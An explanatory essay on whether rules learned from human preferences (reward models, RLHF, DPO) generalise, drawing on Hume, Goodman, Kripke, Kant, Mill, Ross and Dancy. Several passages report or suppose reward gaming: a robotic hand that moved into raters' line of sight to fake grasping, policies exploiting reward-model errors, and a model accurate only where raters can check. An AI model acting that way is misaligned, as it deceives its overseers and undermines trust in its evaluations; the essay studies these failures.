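# Whether rules learned from human preferences generalise beyond the training distribution

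## How human preferences are turned into a rule, and what it means for the rule to generalise

Preference-based training is a family of methods that use records of human choices to shape an AI model's behaviour. A person reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. A developer gathers thousands of these records and adjusts the model until it tends to produce the kind of response people chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or tact. A program can check a maths answer or test a piece of code. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that preferences are for cases where there is no right answer to check against.

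People judge a finite number of cases, but a widely used model is used in a practically endless range of situations. Developers therefore rely on what the model learned from the judged cases to guide its behaviour in cases nobody judged. Whether this is justified depends a good deal on what the model learned, which in turn depends on how training works.

### From a choice to a score

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, gives an example in which a rater compares two responses to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Response B attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks A.

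Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer one response to another. Raters of early versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, used an eight-point scale with no tie option, while other interfaces use five points with a tie in the middle. According to Lambert, almost everyone then discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which response won, so strong and slight preferences are recorded the same way.

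To get from records to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score, r, and ties the scores to choices by a formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A, and if A scores two points more, the chance is 88%.

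The scores come from a reward model, typically a language model with one extra layer on the end that outputs a single number for a whole response. At the start of training, the scores are arbitrary. The developer feeds in pairs from the preference data and adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice.

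| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picked A | Loss if the rater picked B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order produce the largest loss, so they influence training the most. The method is old but still used. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model built this way from a 72-billion-parameter language model and calls its score a proxy for quality.

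*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), a single number captures them, only the difference between scores affects the choice, and comparisons are independent and unaffected by who the rater was. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. A predicted 73% preference for A could mean that every rater wavers, or that 73% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Because the formula ignores who the rater was, the reward model gives the same gap between scores in both cases.

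Raters also make mistakes. Under the basic formula, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two options grows. People still sometimes err when the gap is large, so Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that the human answered at random. Other errors are systematic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong.

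*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding 100 points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices. The training data therefore never fix an absolute level for the scores. A reward model can rank two very bad answers correctly without its scores showing that both are bad.

### From scores to behaviour

A reward model only scores. The model that answers users is the policy, and developers have several ways of making the scores count.

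The simplest method is best-of-N, which generates N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the top one. It doesn't change the policy. A close relative, rejection sampling, also trains the policy on the top-scoring responses. Because best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring response, it selects for outliers. Suppose one response in a hundred has a quirk that the reward model scores far too high. A user would see the quirk 1% of the time with a single response, about 15% of the time when N is 16, and 63% of the time when N is 100.

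The usual alternative is reinforcement learning. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

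A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gave A and B equally often, and A scores one point higher. With β at 1, the new policy favours A over B by 73 to 27, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.1, it favours A by about 22,000 to 1. Actual training runs stop short of the theoretical optimum, but optimisation can still turn a moderate majority among raters into near-certainty in behaviour. If the one-point gap was a mistake by the reward model, optimisation amplifies the mistake to the same degree.

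Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed to do without the separate reward model. They read the relation above backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy. Write p for the probability of a response under the policy in training and q for its probability under the starting model. Then

r(a) − r(b) = β × [log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b))]

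The rescaling term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the recorded choices. Training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the biggest changes where the two are currently ranked in the wrong order. DPO needs no reinforcement learning loop, but it still relies on all the Bradley-Terry assumptions. Zhao notes that it trains only on the recorded comparisons unless somebody collects new ones.

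The standard full-scale example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Forty contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for a first round of supervised training, then ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning followed on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so even during training, the reward model mostly scored responses that no person had seen.

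### In what sense this is a rule

Training on human preferences produces a scoring function if the result is a reward model, or a disposition to respond in certain ways if it is a policy. It need not produce an explicit statement such as "prefer the answer that gives the mechanism". Both the scoring function and the disposition can count as rules here because they determine the outcome in new cases. A reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything the raters read, and the score doesn't indicate whether the text is unfamiliar.

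The process does include written principles, but at an earlier stage. OpenAI gave the InstructGPT contractors pages of instructions on how to rank answers for helpfulness, truth and harm. In the pipeline described above, those instructions reached the model only through the contractors' choices as they tried to follow them. Some developers now also publish a specification, which states how a model should behave. Lambert observes that outsiders mostly cannot check how such a document shapes the data and, through the data, the model's behaviour. The stated rule is separate from the learned rule, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

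It also matters whose preferences the rule is learned from. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to "human values".

### Four ways for conditions to change

A learned rule is fitted to the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of prompts, responses and judges behind the data. We can only answer whether it generalises if we specify which of these has changed.

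The rule may have to apply to **new prompts**, as when the raters compared explanations of the sky and the user asks about a tax return. InstructGPT is an early, fairly encouraging example. Its training data contained very few instructions about code or in languages other than English, yet the model could summarise code and answer questions about it, and sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

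The rule may have to generalise to **new kinds of response**. The prompts stay the same, but the answers differ from those that raters compared, perhaps because a newer model wrote them. If the reward model has in effect learned to score length, it will do well as long as longer answers are better, but it will score padded answers too highly.

**New judges, or changed preferences.** When the judges or their preferences change, the standard for a correct answer changes too, whereas new prompts or responses leave it in place. Statisticians call this concept shift, and more data from the old judges does not help. Lambert asks whether labels given by paid raters at work reflect the preferences of the people who use the product, and adds that even one person's preferences change over time and depend on context.

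Raters usually compare responses from the starting model. Training then moves the policy towards responses that nobody rated but that the reward model scores highly, including some it scores too highly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses would not in general fix these scoring errors. The argument assumes, realistically, that no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human judgment exactly. Fitting the reward model then finds the parameters that work best for the starting model's responses, and different parameters would usually work better for the new ones.

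The KL penalty limits how far a model can exploit weaknesses in the learned reward. Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the problem more directly, but it is expensive. Christiano and colleagues kept asking people to compare examples of the agent's latest behaviour, and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting those weaknesses. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat this process, but most of their comparisons were of outputs from the earlier, supervised models.

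In practice, these changes tend to happen together. When Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) move reward models from one preference dataset to another in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the prompts, response style and annotation procedure can all change at once, so a drop in accuracy isn't enough to tell which change caused it.

### Whether the score or the policy went wrong

One reason a trained model may behave badly in a new situation is that the reward model gives bad behaviour a high score. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which researchers used human judgments of flat images to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead of towards the object. The raters could not tell the difference from that angle, so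 the scores wrongly rewarded this behaviour.

The other explanation is that the scores are correct but the policy learns the wrong rule from them. Imagine a reward model that scores every response correctly, and a policy that learns to refuse dangerous requests from English examples alone. "Refuse dangerous requests" and "refuse dangerous requests in English" earn identical scores throughout training. If the policy has learned the narrower rule, it will comply with a dangerous request in Welsh. The reward model would have given that response a low score, but in ordinary use the policy runs without it.

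A developer can test whether the reward model or the policy is at fault by having the reward model score the bad response. A high score suggests the fault is in the reward model, and a low score suggests it is in the policy. The test loses most of its value after DPO because the only available score comes from the network being tested, so the developer has to go back to human judges. Better preference data may fix a reward model that scores responses wrongly, but it will not fix a policy that learned the wrong habit from good scores unless the developer also trains the policy in situations where the right and wrong habits lead to different behaviour.

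### Three claims that go by the name of generalisation

The weakest claim, average-case fit, is that the rule has a low error rate over cases from a stated distribution. To support it, a developer holds back a random part of the data and tests the rule on that part. This test is easy to run and gives good but limited evidence. If a rule makes no errors on 3,000 randomly drawn cases, its true error rate on such cases is very probably below one in a thousand. A rate of one in a thousand would still mean a thousand failures in a million conversations, and the test doesn't show whether those failures are trivial or grave.

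A stronger claim is that the rule holds under a stated shift in conditions. Randomly held-back data cannot support this claim, because they come from the old conditions. Supporting it requires a test under the new conditions, or an argument about what stays constant between the two. Ouyang and colleagues ran such a test for new judges. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as those who had. This is evidence that the rule generalises across one modest shift. But the comparison was easy, because InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that two groups with rather different tastes could have agreed on it. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

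The strongest claim is universal validity, meaning that the rule holds in every case to which it applies, however rare or new. A single counterexample refutes this claim. Testing a sample of cases can't prove it, although a thorough search that finds no counterexamples should raise confidence somewhat. Establishing it requires a check of every case, if there are few enough, a proof, or a mechanism that enforces the rule on each output. This is easy for some rules. For example, a few lines of code can check that a response is all in lower case and block it if it isn't. Nobody has a comparable check for tact, or for most of what raters are asked to judge.

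A claim that a rule works in every environment has to specify which environments count. Zhao defines performance under shift as the worst result over a family of possible environments, and warns that too wide a family includes environments where the right answers are arbitrary and no rule could do well, while too narrow a family may leave out the change that actually happens.

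## Whether finitely many examples can fix a rule

Philosophers have long debated two problems about learning rules from examples. The problem of justification, which David Hume raised in 1748, is what entitles us to expect a regularity to continue if it has held so far. The problem of content is how to determine which regularity to continue, since the examples fit many. Nelson Goodman, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke raised versions of this second problem in the twentieth century, and it is the more awkward one for preference-based training.

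### Hume on bread

Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, points out that "bread has always nourished me" and "the next loaf will nourish me" are different claims. Everyone infers the second from the first, and Hume asks what argument justifies that inference.

Hume considers two kinds of argument that the future will resemble the past. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, shows that denying the conclusion leads to a contradiction. But there is no contradiction in nature changing its course. We can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. The other kind argues from experience that the future will resemble the past because it has done so before. This assumes that past experience is a guide to the future, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

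More observations don't remove the difficulty. People draw a conclusion from a hundred uniform cases that they would not draw from one, and Hume cannot find the reasoning that explains the difference. More cases can put a statistical limit on an error rate, but that limit holds only if the next case comes from the same distribution, which is the assumption Hume questions.

One objection to Hume is that he relies on experience every day. He replies that he is quite satisfied as an agent, but as a philosopher he still wants to know the foundation of the inference from past to future. A child who has burned a hand on a candle avoids candles without being led to do so by any subtle argument. Hume concludes that something other than reasoning makes us expect the future to resemble the past.

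Hume remarks that nothing is as alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Only some resemblances support a prediction, and the principle that the future will resemble the past doesn't help us tell which.

### Goodman on emeralds

Goodman made this gap precise in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because t has not arrived, also grue. The same evidence therefore fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But an emerald first examined after t will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

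Goodman argues that which predicates look artificial depends on the vocabulary we start from. This is his reply to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. He introduces a partner, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time.

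Goodman's solution is entrenchment. People have projected "green" from examined things to unexamined ones many times and have never done so with "grue". When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he tells us to keep the one with the better entrenched predicate. This requires the learner or its community to have a history of projections.

Entrenchment, however, depends only on past habit. If our ancestors had projected "grue", it would be the entrenched predicate, and their predictions, not ours, would have been valid under the theory. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that the theory fails to solve the riddle. Goodman would not have been much troubled by the charge that he had only described good practice, since he thought justifying induction could involve nothing more. But a developer who wants to know whether a learned rule will hold next year needs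 more than a description of past habits.

### Wittgenstein's pupil and Kripke's sums

Goodman's rival hypotheses are about emeralds, while Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises the problem for rules that people teach one another. A pupil who has learned to write out number series is asked to keep adding 2. He does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he says he went on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

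The teacher could explain further, but the pupil might take the explanation in an unexpected way too. This leads to Wittgenstein's paradox. If some interpretation can make any action accord with a rule, another can make it conflict with the rule, and then there is neither accord nor conflict. Wittgenstein regards this as a misunderstanding. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases.

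Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) turned these remarks into a sharper challenge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that Kripke presented it only as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic proposes that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, sets out like this:

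x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If you meant quus, you should have answered 5 to use the word as you did before. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen gives the challenge as a question: what makes you so sure that you used the sign to mean plus? The sceptic does not dispute arithmetic, and grants you a perfect memory and full access to your own mind. Kripke calls the proposal that you meant quus wild, but it is logically possible, so some fact about you ought to refute it.

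The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the facts that Kripke considered and rejected. Your past answers don't help, because they all involved numbers below 57. If you have added larger numbers, the sceptic picks a higher threshold. Perhaps you once gave yourself a general instruction, such as to put two heaps of marbles together and count the result, but the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count". You may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps held 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5.

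Kripke also doesn't accept that you must have meant plus because it is the simpler rule. Simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule you meant. And people don't seem to look for the best explanation of their past sums to work out what they mean by "plus".

Kripke sets two conditions for a successful answer to his sceptic. It must identify a fact that distinguishes addition from every rival rule, including those that differ from it only on numbers nobody has tried. It must also show why you should say 125 when asked for 68 + 57, not just why you do. Philosophers mostly accept the first condition but disagree about whether meaning something by a word creates an "ought".

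### Dispositions

Your past answers are finite, but you would have said 125 if anyone had asked earlier. Perhaps, then, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum. This reply requires only that a learner respond in a regular way, as a pocket calculator does.

However, dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a fragile glass on Earth would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there. In the same sense, you would give the sum of two enormous numbers if your present dispositions could operate on them. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas adding those numbers might take a brain the size of the universe. With a brain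 like that you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows that you have the potential to be world champion.

Error is the more serious problem, in part because it arises even with ordinary numbers. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means plus and gets it wrong. But if dispositions fix meaning, Smith means addition without carrying and 28 is correct, so we can't distinguish following one rule badly from following another well.

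Jared Warren (2020) tries to restore the difference by counting only stable dispositions under normal conditions, when the person is clear-headed and not drunk or exhausted. But Smith could be sober and well rested and still forget to carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general objection. Warren's conditions have to exclude the possibility that a person means some quus-like function and errs by giving the ordinary sum. It is hard to see how they could exclude every such function without stipulating that the person means addition, which is the fact the theory was supposed to explain.

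### Correction by other people

Kripke, responding on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that no fact about you alone settles what you meant. He argues that the rest of us may say you mean plus when your answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and your mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because it lets us tell a grocer we can deal with from one who will calculate the bill using quus. It also explains why Smith's answer is wrong, since other people carry when they add.

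Wittgenstein's text offers some support for this. He says that a person goes by a signpost only where there is an established custom of using signposts, and that thinking you are obeying a rule is different from obeying it. On this view, besides having a reliable disposition, a learner has to give the answers that other people give, and other people have to be there to check them.

The community's past answers are finite too. Wright (1984) holds that the community ultimately does no better than the lone speaker at securing objective meaning. If nobody has ever added numbers above some size, the sceptic can ask whether we all meant quus. Boghossian adds that the communal reply itself relies on a rule for when to say that somebody means plus. That rule also has quus-like rivals, and those who give the communal reply have already given up the sort of fact that would exclude them.

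The communal account works best where people have already given their verdicts. In preference-based training, agreement among raters can establish a standard for the comparisons they judged, but not yet for comparisons nobody has judged.

### Pettit's account of teaching

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit tries to give other people a role in what makes rule-following correct without reducing correctness to agreement. He imagines creatures much like us who do not yet follow rules and asks which ordinary practices would lead them to start.

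Pettit's account begins with what he calls sensitisation. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at triangular doors will soon peck at new triangular doors in other colours. Pettit notes that a simple robot could do the same. The pigeon and the robot both extend a pattern to new cases, but he denies that either follows a rule, because neither can think of the pattern as a target it might miss.

The creatures develop further when they act together. Pettit imagines them hunting a kind of animal he calls a "tigroo". To hunt it together, each hunter must have the kind in mind and assume that the others do too. But if two hunters disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, they might walk away without settling the disagreement.

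Teacher and pupil assume that they are tracking the same thing, so when they disagree, at least one of them must have gone wrong. They look for whatever got in the way, such as distance, bad light or colour blindness, and often defer to the majority. For Kripke's Wittgenstein, the majority view would settle the question, but Pettit treats it as fallible evidence about the pattern. He cites a suggestion that earlier generations failed to see violet, a colour that began to appear in paintings only from the 1860s.

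This account requires a learner to respond reliably to instances, treat the pattern as separate from its own responses, and take disagreement as a sign that somebody, possibly itself, has made a mistake. The learner need not do this all the time. Pettit compares habit to a herd of cattle that a cowboy leaves alone until an animal strays. Someone who calls a pepper a tomato out of habit is still in control if the first bite makes them reconsider.

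A reward model is closer to the pigeon. It extends a pattern to new text, and a developer's corrections change its future scores. It can do both without representing the standard as separate from its scores or looking for the source of a disagreement. A language model that revises its draft after comparing it with a written specification comes closer to what Pettit describes, though it also learned how to read the specification from examples.

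Even for humans, Pettit's account doesn't fully answer the quus problem, because it deals mainly with disagreement. Creatures who all shared the same quus-like disposition would never disagree about the odd cases, so nothing would prompt a correction. Pettit can reply that their word would refer to the quus-like pattern. That is reasonable as an account of what their word means, but whether two learners pick up the same pattern still depends on the dispositions they happen to share.

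### Rule-following applied to AI

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) draw on Wittgenstein to discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argue that words and formulas never fully determine how to apply them. People mostly apply them the same way because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture, and have had similar training. A machine lacks this background, so it may carry out an instruction in a way that nobody expected.

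Listing exceptions doesn't solve this problem. If a system has to pack oranges as tightly as possible, it may squeeze them. The developer can forbid squeezing, but the system then finds the next-best way to pack them, which may be unwelcome for another reason. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya recommend showing machines how people of varied backgrounds carry out instructions in many contexts. In one version, which they call feedback training, the machine acts and a trainer says only whether the result was satisfactory. The trainer gives no reasons because the machine could misinterpret those too. The machine links each verdict to the trainer's psychological, social and cultural profile.

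This is close to preference-based training, but it usefully adds the trainer's profile to each verdict, so the machine can learn that different people apply the same instruction differently. The profile doesn't solve underdetermination, though, because verdicts without reasons are just more examples, and many rules will fit them. Leaving out the reasons may even make the problem worse, since a reason such as "this one explains the mechanism" can distinguish two rules that agree on every verdict so far.

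Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya accept that new situations remain a problem. They imagine a chess tournament with a one-minute limit per move, in which a player accidentally knocks over some pieces and puts them back. The existing rules don't settle whether the time spent on that counts, and any new rule will have gaps of its own. They think people can reassess such a case as it arises, while a machine needs all its guidelines in advance. That contrast fits a calculator better than a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing how people handle odd cases. Whether it handles them as its users would want has to be tested by experiment. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya offer a framework and leave the experiments to later work.

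### Whether a network's leanings answer the sceptic

A quus-like rule for preference data is easy to build. If raters always chose the clearer explanation and never saw a request of 2,000 words or more, their choices fit the rule "prefer the clearer explanation". They also fit "prefer the clearer explanation if the request is under 2,000 words, and otherwise prefer the more flattering one". The number of such rivals doubles with each unjudged comparison. If 20 comparisons remain unjudged and each could go either way, there are 2^20 ways to complete the record, or slightly over a million, and all of them agree with every choice the raters made.

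The analogy with Kripke's addition example fails in one respect. Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which function you meant. There is a fact about which function a reward model computes, because its fixed weights determine the score of any text, and a developer can find that score by running the model.

But this doesn't tell the developer whether the score is correct. Kripke noted that whether a machine's output counts as a malfunction depends on what its designer intended. A reward model that scores a padded answer too highly is in Smith's position. We can describe it as scoring helpfulness badly or as scoring length well, and the high score is an error only because of the standard people had in mind. In a case like the chess clock, people may not have settled on a standard. If they haven't, the preference data contain no answer for the model to recover, and somebody has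 to decide the case.

In practice, a network's architecture, starting weights, training algorithm and earlier training on human text make some of the rules that fit its data much easier to learn than others. Researchers call this inductive bias. Generalising from examples requires some such bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem makes precise. Inductive bias is also a good reason not to worry about the 2,000-word flattery rule, because that rule has an extra condition that nothing in the data rewards.

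The closest philosophical parallel is David Lewis's (1983) proposal that some properties are more natural than others, and that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition, which makes it a less eligible thing to mean. James Shaw has more recently defended a version that relies on our everyday sense of what counts as a regular and uniform continuation. On either view, a learner gets the rule right if it tends to favour the natural or uniform continuation. Boghossian objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

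A trained network's inductive bias could differ from both Lewis's naturalness, which is meant to be a feature of the world, and Shaw's uniformity, which belongs to common sense. A bias towards simple rules would rule out quus, but it might well select "prefer the longer answer", which has no strange clause in it and is easier to compute than "prefer the more helpful answer". Most of the rival rules that should worry a developer are ordinary, simple ones that happen to coincide with the intended rule in the training data.

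Earlier training on human text probably helps fix the rule, in roughly the way that Goodman's entrenchment does. That text uses "green" and "helpful" in a great many contexts, and "grue" mainly in discussions of philosophy, so a language model starts with many of the groupings that people use. The text also contains a lot of flattery and confidently stated errors, which are human patterns too.

So the leanings explain why a network continues in a certain way, but they don't show that it continues correctly. Wittgenstein draws the same distinction about the signpost when he says that describing how I was trained to react to it gives only a causal connection. To get from the cause to a justification, a developer needs the further premise that this network's leanings favour the rule people intended under the conditions where they will use the network. Experiments can support that premise, but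 models trained on identical data can learn different rules, so evidence about one model does not automatically apply to another.

Hume's charge of circularity applies to this premise, as it does to every claim about what will happen next. The problem is no worse here than for the expectation that bread will nourish us, so it gives no special reason to distrust a reward model that has passed a relevant test. It is, however, a reason not to treat any amount of preference data as proof that a rule holds universally. Kant agreed that experience could not establish strict universality, and he looked for moral rules elsewhere.

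## Moral and legal rules drawn from experience

Kant looked beyond experience because he distinguished two kinds of universality. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he argues that experience teaches us that a thing is so, but never that it could not be otherwise. A generalisation from experience, such as "all bodies are heavy", has only comparative universality, meaning that nobody has yet observed an exception. Strict universality allows no possible exception, and Kant thinks that judgments which have it, such as those of mathematics, must come from reason. Treating an observed regularity as strictly universal extends a claim about most cases to all cases, which is the step from average-case fit to universal validity described earlier.

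### Practical rules and moral laws

Kant argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a moral law must carry absolute necessity. "You ought not to lie" binds every rational being, not just humans or people in certain circumstances. A precept that rests on human nature or circumstances lacks this necessity, because those could have been different. Kant concludes that a precept with any empirical support, even if only in its motive, can be a practical rule but never a moral law. He allows examples to encourage people by showing that they can do what the law commands, but not to take the place of the principle. On this view, no amount of preference data could be the source of a moral law.

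Kant's argument does not show that rules drawn from experience are useless. He says that applying moral laws takes a power of judgment sharpened by experience, partly to tell which cases fall under them, so even a learner who had the right principle would still need experience with cases. The argument also does not show that a rule drawn from experience must fail somewhere, since such a rule could match the moral law in every case and still lack necessity. The conclusion depends on the premise that morality consists of absolutely necessary laws. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the rest of the reasoning and say that practical rules are all we have.

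Kant calls conformity to the moral law "contingent and precarious" when it happens for some reason other than the law itself. His example is a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. He charges the same prices as an honest shopkeeper as long as honesty is profitable. Similarly, a model that learned to be accurate only where raters could check its answers would do as well on those questions as a model that is accurate everywhere, but it may be inaccurate on questions that nobody can check.

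### Mill's almanac

John Stuart Mill accepted that practical rules come from experience and have exceptions. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he holds that actions are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness. Critics objected that nobody has time to work out an action's effects before doing it. Mill answers that people have had all of human history to learn what different kinds of action tend to do, and that the familiar rules against murder and theft record what they learned. He calls these rules secondary principles and compares them to the Nautical Almanac, which sailors take to sea with the astronomy already calculated.

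Mill thinks people can keep improving moral rules indefinitely, and that no rule of conduct can be framed so that it needs no exceptions. When two of these secondary principles conflict, he uses the principle of utility to decide between them. Their authority therefore comes from utility, and lasts only as long as they serve it. Mill's comparison of the rules to a nautical almanac also suggests that they can go out of date, a point he didn't need for his argument. Astronomers calculate an almanac for a particular year, and an old one will mislead a sailor even if it was accurate when new.

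Preference data differ from Mill's stock of experience because they record verdicts instead of consequences. A rater who prefers a confident answer about a tax return never finds out whether the tax office accepted the return. A reward model also has no equivalent of the principle of utility. If it has learned to favour both brevity and completeness, and a new request brings them into conflict, its score will favour one over the other, but the model has no further standard for checking the result.

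Mill used paired comparisons for one purpose, to rank pleasures. He held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, and that the majority decides if they disagree. This is close to a preference dataset, except that the judges must know both options well. A rater who cannot follow either of two mathematical proofs would not qualify to compare them.

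### Whether a reason keeps its force in the next case

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, denies that all our duties derive from utility or any other single standard. He lists several basic duties, which he calls prima facie duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return services, see that happiness goes to those who merit it, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. The fact that an act would keep a promise always counts in its favour, and makes the act right unless some other morally significant feature outweighs the promise. Ross thinks someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise to prevent a serious accident, but not to produce only slightly more good. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for another, he thinks we should keep it.

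Ross thinks we learn moral principles from cases, much as we learn arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, finds the same with balls, and eventually sees that it is in the nature of two and two to make four. In the same way, we see that keeping one particular promise is right as far as it goes, then see the same of another, and eventually see that it is true of any promise. Ross regards the resulting principle as self-evident, so it is more than a summary of the cases that led to it. But he thinks we can have only a probable opinion about whether an act is right overall, because every act has effects we don't know about and no principle tells us how to weigh one duty against another.

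A preference record contains only the less secure kind of judgment. It shows that a rater who weighed honesty against kindness preferred a blunt, honest answer to a kind, evasive one, but not how much weight the rater gave to each value.

Jonathan Dancy argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. He calls this the holism of reasons and thinks it holds for reasons of every sort. For example, if something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drag that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. The drug reverses the usual reason rather than outweighing it. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count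 in its favour for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. And wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that does not make the act any better.

If Dancy is right, no number of past cases guarantees that a feature will count the same way in the next one. He still thinks experience is useful, because an experienced judge learns the range of differences a feature can make, much as a competent speaker learns the many uses of "and", some of which have little to do with joining things together. We can infer from a past case only that a feature might matter in a new one, so we should check whether it does. Dancy admits that the demand to explain how people learn from moral experience is the hardest of the objections about rationality to answer.

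Dancy's opponents, the generalists, can reply by writing the exceptions into the principle, so that a promise counts in favour of an act unless the act is immoral or the promise was made under duress. Dancy responds that the absence of duress is a condition that allows the promise to be a reason, and is not itself a reason to keep it. He sees no need for every reason to come with a complete list of such conditions. He may be right about what a reason is, but a developer who wants to predict verdicts still needs to know the conditions.

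A more damaging reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), is that reasons can depend on context in a way that itself follows a principle. If pleasure is good unless it is malicious, for example, then it counts differently in different cases, as Dancy holds, but one short principle covers them all. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge also argue that people could not reliably judge new cases well, as some people do, unless there were a finite number of reasons and a finite number of conditions that affected those reasons in regular ways. Critics answer that people know many things in other areas without using principles.

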